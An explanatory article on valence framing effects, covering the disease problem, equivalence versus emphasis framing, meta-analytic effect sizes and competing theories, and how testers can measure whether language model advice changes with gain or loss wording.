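# Measuring valence framing effects in language model answers to decision questions

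## What valence framing is and what can be measured

Valence framing means putting a fact in favourable or unfavourable terms without changing the fact, and each such wording is a valence frame. Suppose a patient with lung cancer asks a language model, "Should I have this operation?" The model could use the gain wording, which counts survivors, and answer that of 100 people who have the surgery, 90 survive it and the recovery period, and 34 are alive five years later. It could also use the loss wording, which counts deaths, and answer that 10 of the 100 die during surgery or the recovery period, and 66 are dead after five years. Subtracting each number from 100 converts one answer into the other.

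These figures appear in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, and come from an earlier study of how people choose between treatments for lung cancer. The study's alternative to surgery was radiation therapy. Of 100 patients who have radiation, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five, compared with 68 and 34 for surgery. Surgery therefore carries a risk of early death but offers a better chance of living five years. Which treatment a patient should prefer depends on how much the patient values the near years against the later ones. A tester who asks a model such a question therefore usually cannot mark the advice right or wrong, but can check whether it stays the same when only the wording changes.

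### The disease problem and description invariance

The best-known demonstration that wording changes people's choices is the disease problem from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). In short classroom questionnaires, university students chose between two programmes for a disease that threatened to kill 600 people in the United States. The questionnaires described the programmes' outcomes to one group as lives saved and to another as deaths.

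| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (152 students) | 200 people saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is: 28% chose it |
| Loss (155 students) | 400 people die: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die: 78% chose it |

If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die, so the sure option is the same in both rows. The gamble is the same too, and it also saves 200 people on average. Most students nevertheless chose the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that researchers have since found this pattern again in hundreds of studies.

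Each group saw only one version, so the experiment did not show that any individual student answered inconsistently. But if the two groups were alike, at least about 50% of students (72 minus 22) would take the sure option under one wording and the gamble under the other. With a language model, a tester can come closer to testing an individual by asking the same model both versions in separate conversations, so that it answers each without having seen the other. However, a model's answers can also differ when the tester repeats the identical question.

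Each majority choice can be rational on its own. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a person may prefer either the sure 200 lives or the gamble, but may not switch preferences when the same outcomes are described differently. Switching violates description invariance, the principle that "the preference between options should be independent of their description," as Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1986. They considered this principle more secure than transitivity (the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C), which some theorists had given up. They counted two descriptions as the same problem if the decision maker would see them that way on reflection. The principle then requires the same choice under both descriptions, even from someone who has not reflected.

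One way to satisfy description invariance is to convert every description into a standard form before weighing it, for instance by always restating the number of deaths as the number of survivors. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that human vision does something like this effortlessly, so a white circle still looks white and circular from a sharp angle in dim light. People do not spontaneously do the same with the options in a decision. Description invariance extends fairly directly from preferences to advice. If two users want the same things and give a model the same facts, the model should recommend the same course to both.

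### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

Description invariance applies only when two descriptions carry the same information. Equivalence framing describes the same facts in wordings that imply each other, such as "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die". The disease problem is the standard case, although work such as *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* has led researchers to dispute how equivalent its two versions are.

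In emphasis framing, the versions stress different considerations. Kühberger borrows an example from political science, in which a speaker presents government help for the poor either as a humanitarian act or as public spending. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* also distinguishes the two kinds of framing by whether the versions are logically equivalent. In the case of the operation, one answer might emphasize the extra patients who are alive after five years and another the weeks of pain after surgery. Both could be accurate, but they give different information, so two patients who read different answers could make different decisions without being inconsistent.

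A study can present the same facts in every condition and still use emphasis framing. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people took part in an experiment on US defence spending. The chatbots gave the same accurate facts but were instructed to present the issue through either pacifist or fiscally conservative values. This is emphasis framing because neither an appeal to peace nor an appeal to thrift can be derived from the other.

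Most published framing research uses emphasis framing. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing papers from 1997 to 2007, of which about 60% used emphasis framing and about 20% used equivalence framing. The words "framing effect" in a title therefore do not guarantee that the researchers held the information constant.

### Attribute, risky-choice and goal framing

Even studies that compare favourable with unfavourable wording differ in design. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, attributed the literature's mixed results to researchers using the word "framing" for different procedures, and sorted those procedures into three types.

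- Attribute framing describes one property of a thing in favourable or unfavourable terms, as when Levin and Gaeth, in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, had consumers rate ground beef labelled "75% lean" or "25% fat". It affects how people evaluate the thing.
- Risky-choice framing describes options that differ in risk as gains or as losses, as in the disease problem. It affects how willing people are to take a risk.
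- Goal framing describes what people gain by acting or lose by failing to act: "if you have the operation, you gain a better chance of living five years", or "if you refuse the operation, you lose that chance". It affects how persuasive a message is.

Different types of valence framing require different measurements. In *Extending decision making competence to special populations*, Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2015) scored attribute framing as the difference between average ratings on a six-point scale. For risky-choice framing, researchers measure which option people choose.

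The two kinds of framing can also push in different directions. In the disease problem, loss wording moved people towards the gamble, whereas in attribute framing, unfavourable wording makes the thing described look worse. If a patient is considering a risky operation, talk of deaths would be expected to make surgery more tempting based on the disease problem, but less tempting based on the ground beef example. When people chose between lung cancer treatments, the figures for deaths made surgery less tempting and moved them towards radiation, which nobody dies during. A tester who predicts that a model will turn "more cautious" under loss wording therefore has to say which design the prediction is for.

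The question about the operation, which gives one treatment and one survival rate, is closest to attribute framing, although the patient wants a decision rather than a rating. Researchers who test language models have begun to distinguish between these designs. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) classes its scenarios as risky-choice framing and separates them from work on attributes and work on advice.

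### Question sensitivity, answer valence and user effect

When a patient consults a chatbot, the patient's words or the model's can carry valence, and this may change what the patient does. Studies often call all three "framing bias" without distinguishing them.

Question sensitivity is how much a model's advice changes when the user rewords the question without changing the facts. For example, one patient writes, "My surgeon says 90 of 100 patients survive this operation. Should I have it?" Another asks the same question but writes that 10 of 100 patients die. The tester compares the two recommendations.

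Answer valence is how favourably or unfavourably the model itself words the facts. For example, a patient might give the model a leaflet that states both figures and ask what it means. The tester checks whether the model mentions the 90, the 10 or both.

User effect is how much an answer's valence changes people's decisions. To measure it, a researcher gives some patients an answer with the gain wording and others one with the loss wording, then counts how many in each group choose the operation.

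Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a model might recommend the operation to the patient who mentions survivors and tell the patient who mentions deaths that it is unsure, while telling both, in identical words, that 90 of 100 patients live and 10 die. This model has question sensitivity, but its answers do not differ in valence. The two patients may well decide differently, but that would not be a user effect, because both received the facts in the same wording and are following different recommendations.

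A model's advice can be consistent even when its answers have a marked negative valence. For example, a model might recommend the operation however the question is worded, but always write that 10 of 100 patients die, never that 90 live. Readers who have already heard both figures from their surgeons may make the same decision as they would have if the model had written that 90 live.

A user effect can exist even if the model's advice is steady and its answers always state both figures. A researcher could write one answer about survivors and one about deaths, give them to two groups of patients, and find that the groups decide differently. Those patients are susceptible to valence, but this model wouldn't give them such one-sided answers.

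A model therefore sways its users through valence only when its answers lean one way and its readers respond to the lean, and each of these needs its own evidence. Question sensitivity affects users through the recommendation instead. The question's framing can also affect the answer's wording, as when a model echoes its user by answering a question about deaths with a sentence about deaths, without changing its recommendation. A tester who records only the recommendation will miss this echo, and one who records only the tone may mistake it for a change of advice.

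### Which studies measure which quantity

Experiments that reword a question and compare a model's choices measure question sensitivity. Chandramouli and Gernand gave six models scenarios in which 600 people, 600 hectares, 600 pieces of equipment or $600,000 were at risk. The safe option kept a third for certain, and the risky option kept either all or none. The models replied with only the letter A or B, which has no valence, so the design cannot measure how a model would word the facts for a user. The researchers also gave the scenarios to 198 students, who read no answers from a model. The students' choices are therefore evidence about framing in people, but not about the effect of a chatbot's wording.

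In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used questions closer to what a chatbot user would ask. They wrote 240 scenarios about health care, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights, and stated the chance of success in each at four levels and in three wordings. Seven models had to recommend an action, advise against it or say that they were uncertain, and add a short explanation. Comparing the recommendations across wordings measures question sensitivity. Three annotators also rated pairs of responses for how risky each made the action sound, which relates to answer valence. But these ratings compare a model's response to gain wording with its response to loss wording, so a model that made every action sound equally dangerous would show no difference. The annotators also did not have to make any decisions based on the responses.

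To measure answer valence, a researcher needs a fixed text or set of facts to compare with the model's wording. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) used news interviews and product reviews in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* They had models summarise each text, had another model label the text and the summary as positive, negative or neutral, and counted how often the labels differed. This is a broader measure than the valence of equivalent wordings, because a summary can also change the tone by leaving things out. The researchers assumed, based on research on people, that a change of framing would affect readers, but did not test this.

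Alessa, Somane and colleagues tested that assumption in the published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025). According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or a model's summaries of them and said whether they would buy the product. This is evidence about users, but it does not isolate the effect of valence on them, because people who read a summary also missed whatever the summary omitted. An experiment that isolated it would give both groups the same facts and the same recommendation and vary only the valence. The researchers also picked examples in which the summary changed the tone drastically, for instance from negative to positive. The paper's figure for answer valence comes from a broad sample of summaries and its figure for buying decisions from a few extreme ones, so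 combining them would not show how much an ordinary summary sways an ordinary customer.

The experiment on defence spending measured a change in people's attitudes after they talked with a chatbot, so it studied influence on users, but through emphasis framing. The two versions of the disease problem are much closer to equivalent, and the results show that people respond to valence. However, the students read a researcher's questionnaire that made no recommendation, so the study doesn't show how they would have chosen if an adviser's "yes" or "no" had accompanied the figures.

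## How much equivalent wording changes people's choices

In the original disease problem, the share of students who chose the sure option was 50 percentage points higher under gain wording than under loss wording. In later experiments on the same problem, the gap has usually been between 20 and 35 points. Other kinds of decision question have produced larger gaps, much smaller ones or none. A tester needs these figures to judge whether a model's advice is more or less sensitive to wording than people's choices are, and to decide how small an effect a test must detect.

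### Effect sizes in percentage points

Researchers usually report framing effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much individuals within a group differ. Suppose people rate an operation on a six-point scale, and the average is 4.0 under gain wording and 3.5 under loss wording. If the standard deviation is 1, d is 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers combine studies that used different scales. By convention, researchers call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

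When people choose between two options, a gap in percentage points is easier to picture. Kühberger converts d by way of a correlation coefficient, r:

r = d / √(d² + 4)

If choices split about evenly overall, r roughly equals the difference between the two groups in the share choosing a given option. A d of 0.60 converts to an r of about 0.29, or 29 percentage points, so about 36% of one group and 64% of the other choose that option. The original disease problem had a d of 1.13, which converts to 49 points, almost exactly the difference Tversky and Kahneman observed.

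The same d corresponds to a smaller difference in percentage points when nearly everyone prefers the same option. A d of 0.60 roughly triples the odds of choosing an option, which raises a share of 36% to about 63%, but a share of 90% only to about 96%. A small gap in points can therefore correspond to a sizeable d if almost everyone answers "yes" under both wordings.

### Risky-choice framing

Kühberger published the first comprehensive meta-analysis of framing in 1998. It combined more than 100 studies with about 30,000 participants, and the average d was 0.31, or about 15 points. Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended the analysis in 2018, correcting for publication bias. Such a correction usually lowers the average effect, because significant results are more likely to be published, but Kühberger reports that this one gave a higher figure of 0.52, or 25 points. The size also depended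 on the task, with d ranging from 0.16 to 0.91 across the design features they compared.

A replication project that reports every result avoids this problem. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, gave the disease problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples, 25 of them from the United States. They named each participant's own country as the one under threat and dropped the original's description of the disease as "Asian". The effect replicated, but at 0.60 (99% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67) it was about half the size of the original. It was statistically significant in 86% of the samples, which is about the share expected if the true effect were 0.60 everywhere, because a typical sample had only about 100 people. The effect varied across samples no more than sampling error would predict, and it did not differ detectably between laboratory and online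 participants.

*Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger replication, run when the story was no longer far-fetched. Between March and May 2020, the researchers collected answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries, recruited through social media. The effect was 0.69, or about 33 points. They had predicted a larger effect than in the earlier project, reasoning that stress makes people more sensitive to wording. People who reported more stress showed only a slightly larger effect, and the two projects also differed in ways other than their participants' stress. Unlike Klein and colleagues, the researchers found that the effect varied substantially between countries.

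Im and Chen (2022) analysed the same survey, which had over 100,000 participants from 49 countries. According to Kühberger, they reported a Cohen's h of 0.61. Cohen's h measures the difference between two percentages, and 0.61 corresponds to a gap of about 30 percentage points when the two are centred on 50%. Because the two papers share their data, they count as one replication.

*Online panels in social science research* reports similar raw percentages. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, 73.7% chose the sure option under gain wording and 41.0% under loss wording. On another service, Prime Panels, the figures were 63.7% and 37.1% among participants who had passed a screening test. About a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers had seen the disease problem before, but this did not change the size of the effect. Rachev and colleagues, who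 had a far larger sample, did find a smaller effect among people who recognised the problem. A language model has very probably met the problem many times in its training text, so its answers to the original version may be poor evidence of how it handles new questions.

All of these replications use one story, with 600 lives and a one-in-three chance. To find out how far the effect depends on such details, DeKay, Rubinchik and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies*, ran what they call metastudies, each made up of many tiny experiments with different combinations of features. In one metastudy, they replaced human lives with money, animals or crops, multiplied the amounts by anything from a tenth to ten, used 13 different probabilities, and changed the order and layout of the options. The effect persisted through almost all of these changes and averaged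 about 26 points, by Kühberger's account. To the researchers' surprise, it was up to twice as large when the certain option was made slightly risky.

The framing effect is smaller for extreme probabilities, such as 1% or 99%, than for moderate ones, according to *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect*. Many medical risks are close to these extremes, so the disease problem may overstate how much rewording changes a choice about a rare complication. The effect also shrinks when the description of the sure option gives both the lives saved and the lives lost, although *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) still reports an effect.

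### Estimates that correct for unpublished studies

The meta-analysis *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) found a much lower figure, an average effect of 0.50 in experiments that showed each participant only one wording. It combined 146 experiments in total, with 49,564 participants, who judged moral cases worded in terms of gains or losses. It excluded medical decisions people make for themselves but included those they make for someone else.

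The researchers then plotted each result against its precision. If journals published everything, small studies would scatter evenly on both sides of the average. Instead, few small studies had small effects, and a cluster of results lay along the line where a result becomes statistically significant. To correct for this, the researchers used a method called trim and fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the plot is symmetrical. Adding 93 studies lowered the average to 0.22, or about 11 points.

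One correction raised the estimate and the other cut it by more than half. For the disease problem itself, the large replications are better evidence than either correction. The 36 samples of Klein and colleagues, which were not selected for their results, gave 0.60. In the collection of McDonald and colleagues, the published experiments on the unmodified disease problem averaged a similar 0.55. Trim and fill treats any asymmetry in the plot as a sign of missing studies, so it probably removed some of the true effect here as well.

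The lower figure is harder to dismiss for other scenarios. Of the 243 effect sizes that McDonald and colleagues compared by scenario, 116 came from the unmodified disease problem, 91 from close variants, and only 36 from everything else. Few of those other scenarios have had a large replication. A tester who takes an effect size from a single small experiment on, say, legal advice should allow for the true effect being half as large.

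### Attribute framing

Most questions that people ask a chatbot, like the one about the operation, are closer to attribute framing than to the disease problem. There is less evidence on attribute framing. Kühberger knew of no meta-analysis of attribute framing as a whole, and of only one in a particular field, food.

The meta-analysis *The effect of attribute framing on consumers' attitudes and intentions toward food* (Dolgopolova, Li and colleagues, 2022) combined 76 effect sizes from 25 studies. It included any two-sided description of a product, such as fat against lean or harm against benefit, so some of the pairs were not strictly equivalent. Favourable wording had an average effect of 0.47. The effect was 0.82 for attitudes, meaning how good people thought the product was, but 0.05 for intentions, such as whether they meant to buy it. Kühberger calls this difference somewhat surprising.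 In percentage points, the two effects would be 38 and less than 3.

Framing can affect decisions about a single attribute, even though its effect on food intentions was near zero. In an experiment from *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims*, people chose between two drugs after reading a replication rate, the share of repeat studies that confirm a finding, worded favourably or unfavourably. When the rate was 81%, 90% of participants chose one drug under favourable wording, while 49% chose it under unfavourable wording. At a rate of 92%, the gap was 51 points. At 8%, it was only 8 points (62% against 54%), which could easily be chance in a group of 97 people. The gap was just as clear when the rate was written as "2 of 5" or "4 of 10" instead of a percentage.

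The drug experiment was hypothetical and had only about 50 people in each condition, so the differences it found are imprecise. But the participants made a choice rather than just giving a rating. Food may differ because shoppers have habits, tastes and prices to go on, while people choosing between two unfamiliar drugs have little besides the number in front of them. A patient asking about an unfamiliar operation is probably closer to the people choosing between drugs. Vaccination may be similar. *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2013) describes a study by Bigman and colleagues in which people who read that a vaccine was 70% effective were more willing to have it than people who read that it was 30% ineffective.

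### Goal framing

Health campaigns can tell people what they gain by acting or what they lose by failing to act. On average, the choice makes almost no difference. Kühberger puts the effects in the earlier meta-analyses by O'Keefe and Jensen at about 0.10, or 5 points, and describes those in later ones as very small and mostly insignificant. Gallagher and Updegraff's 2012 meta-analysis of health messages reported attitudes, intentions and behaviour separately, in case combining them had hidden an effect. Kühberger counts their results among the very small ones.

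The direction of the effect is not consistent either. In Florence and colleagues' review of messages about sustainable consumption, positive wording worked better in 12 studies and negative wording in 10. Ainiwaer and colleagues combined 24 randomized trials of messages about cancer and found that loss wording somewhat increased the number of people who got tested for cancer, but only in the short run. Neither gain nor loss wording changed attitudes or intentions.

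Individual experiments still find effects. Peng and colleagues told students that giving up bacon would lower their cholesterol, or that continuing to eat it would raise their cholesterol, and asked whether they would keep eating it. The students were more inclined to stop after the warning (d = 0.40). But a single question with 50 respondents per version is weak evidence compared with dozens of trials. The two messages also convey different facts, since a person could keep eating the same amount of bacon without any further rise in cholesterol. Many goal-framing pairs have this problem, so even a reliable difference between them would not always count as an effect of equivalent wording.

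### Choices between medical treatments

The lung cancer figures come from the best-known study of framing in medicine, which McNeil and colleagues ran in 1982 with patients, physicians and business students. Tversky and Kahneman reported in their 1986 paper that, overall, 18% of those who read the survival figures preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the figures for deaths. The 26-point gap was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

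Peng and colleagues gave Chinese students a similar problem, asking them to advise a relative with cancer. In the problem, 50 of 100 surgery patients survived the operation and 40 were alive after five years. All the radiation patients survived treatment, but only 20 of 100 were alive after five years. On a scale from 1 (certainly radiation) to 6 (certainly surgery), students averaged 3.22 when they read survival figures and 2.68 when they read about deaths. The difference is a d of 0.42, or about 21 points, in the same direction as the 1982 result. The task is also unusually close to what a chatbot does, because the students were giving advice rather than choosing for themselves.

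The same researchers gave other groups the disease problem and a question about a drug described as either helping 70 of 100 patients or failing to help 30. The effects were 0.52 for the disease problem and 0.64 for the drug question. The study used the same population and response scale throughout, but it is too small to show which type of framing is strongest. Each version had 50 readers, so the 95% confidence interval around the 0.42 for cancer treatment runs from about 0.02 to 0.82, which includes both of the other results. All 500 participants were male undergraduates with an average age of 19, whereas most people who face such decisions are much older and many are women.

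That limitation may matter less than it seems, because McDonald and colleagues found no significant difference between students (0.52) and other people (0.46), or between scenarios with human lives at risk (0.51) and without (0.43). These comparisons cannot show how patients behave when the operation is their own, because participants in almost all the experiments only imagined the situation.

### Stakes, experience and thought

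Researchers can't run the disease problem for real, but they can test framing with real money. In one design Kühberger describes, some people choose between winning $2 for certain and a one-in-three chance of winning $6. Others first receive $6, then choose between losing $4 for certain and a two-in-three chance of losing it all. Both groups are choosing between ending up with $2 for certain and a one-in-three chance of ending up with $6. Kühberger and two colleagues varied the size of the payoffs and whether they were real. They found the usual pattern for larger payoffs, but when the amounts were small, people gambled under either wording. The effect therefore doesn't arise just because the stakes are imaginary. However, giving people money and then taking some of it back changes more than the wording, because the loss actually happens.

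Attribute framing has less effect on people who have tried the product. Levin and Gaeth found in 1988 that ratings of "75% lean" and "25% fat" beef differed less once people had tasted it. Poor and Isaac, cited by Kühberger, more recently confirmed that the effect weakens or disappears when people can try the product. The label matters most when people have no other information. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rice cooker they have owned for a year should therefore be harder to sway than someone who asks about surgery they have never had.

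Making people think harder also reduces the effect. Kühberger reports larger effects under time pressure in some studies and smaller ones when researchers made participants deliberate. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) reports that the effect fell from 0.92 to 0.39 when researchers changed the order in which people considered the reasons for each option. Stable traits predict the effect much less well. Neither personality nor a preference for analytical thinking has a consistent relationship with it, and skill with numbers makes little difference.

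### One wording or both

In most experiments, each person sees one wording and the researcher compares two groups, but in a within-person design everyone answers both versions. McDonald and colleagues found an average effect of 0.67 in within-person studies and 0.50 in the others, but warned that this difference does not mean wording has more influence on people who see both versions.

The two figures have different denominators. A comparison of groups divides the average difference by the standard deviation of people's answers. A within-person comparison divides it by the standard deviation of the individual changes, which is often smaller. Suppose loss wording lowers the average rating of an operation by half a point, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1. Comparing groups gives a d of 0.5. If the same people answer both versions and their individual changes have a standard deviation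 of 0.5, the within-person d is 1.0, even though the average change is still half a point.

A tester who puts both versions of every question to a model has a paired design, so the resulting d will usually look larger than the 0.60 from the disease problem, even if the model is no more sensitive to wording than people are. Percentage points avoid this problem. If a model recommends the operation in 70% of conversations under gain wording and 50% under loss wording, the gap is 20 points whether or not the tester paired the questions.

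As in the original disease problem, the gap between groups shows only the minimum share of people who could have switched. A 20-point gap could mean that 20% of people switch in the expected direction and nobody else changes, or that 35% switch in that direction and 15% in the other. McDonald and colleagues criticised an earlier meta-analysis for overlooking this. It had subtracted the average gap from 100% and concluded that wording leaves about 80% of moral intuitions unchanged.

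### What a tester should expect

The human evidence supports different expectations for different kinds of question.

| Decision question | Usual direction | Size of the effect in people |
|---|---|---|
| A sure option or a gamble with the same average result | Loss wording favours the gamble | About 20 to 35 points |
| Two treatments, one with more early deaths and better long-term survival | Loss wording counts against the treatment with early deaths | About 20 to 26 points, from few studies |
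| How good is this, given one percentage? | Loss wording lowers the rating | d of about 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Should I buy or use this, given one percentage? | Loss wording counts against it, if it has any effect | From almost nothing (food) to about 50 points (an unfamiliar drug) |
| An appeal to act, by what is gained or what is lost | None that is consistent | About 5 points or less |

The question "Should I have this operation?" belongs in the fourth row, which has the widest range and the weakest evidence. A test modeled on the disease problem that could detect only gaps of 25 points or more might miss a 10-point effect that would still matter to many patients.

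The ratings in the row above can't fill the gap in that row either, because a change in rating alters a decision only if it carries someone across the line between yes and no. A patient who would accept any operation they rate above 3 out of 6 would still accept one whose rating fell from 5 to 4. Price, habit and the lack of an alternative can also keep a decision the same, which may be why favourable labels made food seem much better but hardly changed what people intended to buy. However, the two food results come from different groups of effect sizes, not from one set of people, so some of the difference between 0.82 and 0.05 may be due to the products and designs in each group.

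Measuring only attitudes or intentions can miss a change in behaviour. The cancer trials found a short-term change in how many people went for tests, but no change in attitudes or intentions. Rachev and colleagues found no relationship between the framing effect in the disease problem and how well participants said they were following pandemic guidelines. That is weak evidence about framed public messages, because the researchers had reworded a puzzle and not the guidelines. To find out whether wording changes how many patients have an operation, researchers have to reword the information about the operation and then count the patients who have it.

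## Why wording changes choices, and when two wordings say the same thing

Psychologists have offered several explanations for why people choose differently when the wording changes. Some attribute the change to how people value gains and losses. Others suspect that the two wordings gave people different information, in which case description invariance would not apply. A tester has to decide whether two wordings give the same information before calling a change in a model's advice inconsistent.

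### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman explained the disease problem with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the wording sets that point. Describing the outcomes as people "saved" makes each survivor a gain, while describing them as people who "die" makes each death a loss. Each additional life saved or lost also counts for a little less than the one before.

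Kühberger gives the formulas for the value v of an outcome x, with the typical figures that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Under gain wording, saving 200 people for certain is worth 200^0.88, or about 106. Saving all 600 is worth about 278, and a one-third chance of that is worth about 93, so the sure option has the higher value. Under loss wording, 400 certain deaths are worth about −438. The loss of all 600 is worth about −627, and a two-thirds chance of that is worth about −418, so the gamble is less bad.

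The 2.25 in the second formula stands for loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. It multiplies both options under loss wording, so it doesn't affect which one is preferred. The preference switches because of the exponent; if it were 1 instead of 0.88, the two options would tie under either wording. The full theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which make moderate and large probabilities count for less than they should, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths looks even less bad.

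The theory predicts the original result but not the results of some variations on it. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021) points out that an outcome in which nobody is saved has a value of zero, so it adds nothing to the value of the gamble. Leaving out the words "and a 2/3 chance that nobody is saved" should therefore make no difference, but the framing effect typically disappears when researchers cut the zero outcome from both versions of the gamble. The 1992 version of the theory also predicted that the effect would reverse for low probabilities, with people gambling on gains and playing safe with losses. Kühberger reports that neither a meta-analysis nor a later modelling study found this reversal. The theory also doesn't cover the ground beef example, because a shopper who reads "75% lean" isn't choosing between a safe option and a risky one.

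### Good and bad words

The traditional explanation of attribute framing is that "lean" brings good things to mind and "fat" brings bad ones, and that these associations influence people's judgments. This explanation correctly predicts that favourable wording raises ratings.

Associations may also contribute to the framing effect in the disease problem. Kühberger and Gradl asked people to evaluate the options one at a time instead of choosing between them. The wording changed how people evaluated the sure option but had little effect on how they evaluated the gamble. On this view, the sure option is attractive as "200 people will be saved" and repellent as "400 people will die" because each wording mentions only the good or only the bad outcome. The gamble mentions both under either wording, so its appeal hardly changes.

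Some evidence suggests that a word's pleasantness is not the only reason wording changes choices. *Perspective in Statements of Quantity, with Implications for Consumer Psychology* compares products labelled with a percentage of fat to products labelled with a percentage "fat free". The researchers concluded that a label sets a perspective from which people interpret the number. With the "fat" label, people's judgments of a product's healthiness varied with the amount of fat.

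### Explanations based on what the options leave out

In the disease problem, the sure option, "200 people will be saved", does not mention the other 400, whereas the gamble states both its good and its bad outcome. Three explanations rely on this difference.

Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by Reyna and Brainerd, holds that people reduce numbers to their simplest meaning, or gist. Under gain wording, the sure option becomes "some people will be saved" and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or nobody will be". People choose the sure option because saving some is better than saving none. Under loss wording, the choice is between "some people will die" and "some people will die or nobody will", so people choose the gamble because it might avoid any deaths. The theory therefore predicts that the framing effect will disappear if the zero outcome is removed, because there is no longer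 a "none" to compare with "some", and will grow if only the zero outcome is kept. Experiments have supported both predictions.

Tombu and Mandel's explicated valence account classes each description as good, bad or mixed by what it explicitly mentions, without comparing "some" with "none". On this account, people prefer a good option (200 saved) to a mixed one (the gamble), and a mixed option to a bad one (400 die).

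Mandel has also proposed that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". Some of the other 400 might then survive too, so the sure option sounds better than the gamble. Similarly, if people read "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die", the sure option sounds worse than the gamble. If people read the options this way, the two versions do not describe the same outcome.

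Researchers have tested the "at least" reading by removing the ambiguity. Simmons and Nelson added the word "exactly" and reported that the framing effect survived, which started a dispute with Mandel. Chick and colleagues trained participants to fill in whatever an option left out, and also reported that the effect was robust. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) adds that the "at least" reading is implausible for gambles with money, which also produce framing effects. Few people would take a promised sum to mean that sum or more.

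All three explanations predict that the framing effect will vanish if the question gives the good and bad parts of both options in full. Most experiments up to about 2022 seemed to confirm this, but they were small, typically with fewer than 100 people answering the complete versions.

### The test with 18 combinations

DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested every combination of full and partial descriptions of the two options. A description can state the good part of an outcome, the bad part or both. With two options, that makes nine combinations under gain wording (people "saved" and "not saved") and nine under loss wording (people who "die" and "do not die"). Comparing each gain combination with each loss combination gives 81 possible framing effects. In samples of 906 online participants and 521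 students, the effect was large, absent or reversed depending on the comparison.

They also found an effect in choices between completely described options, where the theories predicted none. But only 97 people had faced those choices, and the sure option always came first, which can enlarge the effect. DeKay therefore repeated the experiment in 2024 with 1,697 US adults and published the results in 2026. The sample closely matched the census on gender, race, region and income, but it had too few older people and only about half the census share of people with no education beyond high school. DeKay assigned 477 people to the complete descriptions and randomized which option came first.

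Each participant made four choices, all using the same combination out of the 18. The choices concerned a disease threatening 3,000 people, a drought threatening 24,000 acres of crops, a $15,000 investment and a wildfire threatening 7,200 animals. The gamble's chance of success ranged from a quarter to a half, and its average result always equalled that of the sure option.

The table gives six of the 81 comparisons, restated using the numbers from the original disease problem. Each percentage is the share of choices that went to the gamble.

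| Options under gain wording | Options under loss wording | Gain | Loss | Difference in points | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 saved, or 2/3 chance none saved | 400 die, or 1/3 chance none die | 11.3% | 82.3% | +71.0 | +2 |
| Standard problem: 200 saved, or complete gamble | 400 die, or complete gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% | +23.7 | +1 |
| Both options complete | Both options complete | 25.0% | 34.9% | +9.9 | 0 |
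| 200 saved, or 1/3 chance 600 saved | 400 die, or 2/3 chance 600 die | 36.7% | 29.6% | −7.1 | 0 |
| 400 not saved, or complete gamble | 200 do not die, or complete gamble | 35.2% | 25.5% | −9.7 | −1 |
| 400 not saved, or 1/3 chance 600 saved | 200 do not die, or 2/3 chance 600 die | 62.0% | 20.7% | −41.3 | −2 |

The predicted score comes from DeKay and Dou's version of the explicated valence account. A description counts as +1 if it states only the good part, −1 if it states only the bad part and 0 if it states both. Subtracting the sure option's number from the gamble's gives the pull towards the gamble. In the standard problem, the pull is 0 − 1 = −1 under gain wording and 0 − (−1) = +1 under loss wording. The predicted framing effect is half the difference between the two pulls, here +1.

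The scores put the comparisons in nearly the right order. The effect ranged from 71 points in the usual direction to 41 points in the opposite direction, although the underlying outcomes never changed. A large part of what people call a framing effect is therefore a response to which half of the outcome the description mentions. Prospect theory does not account for this pattern, because it does not specify what people infer from a half-described option or how they value a negation such as "400 people will not be saved".

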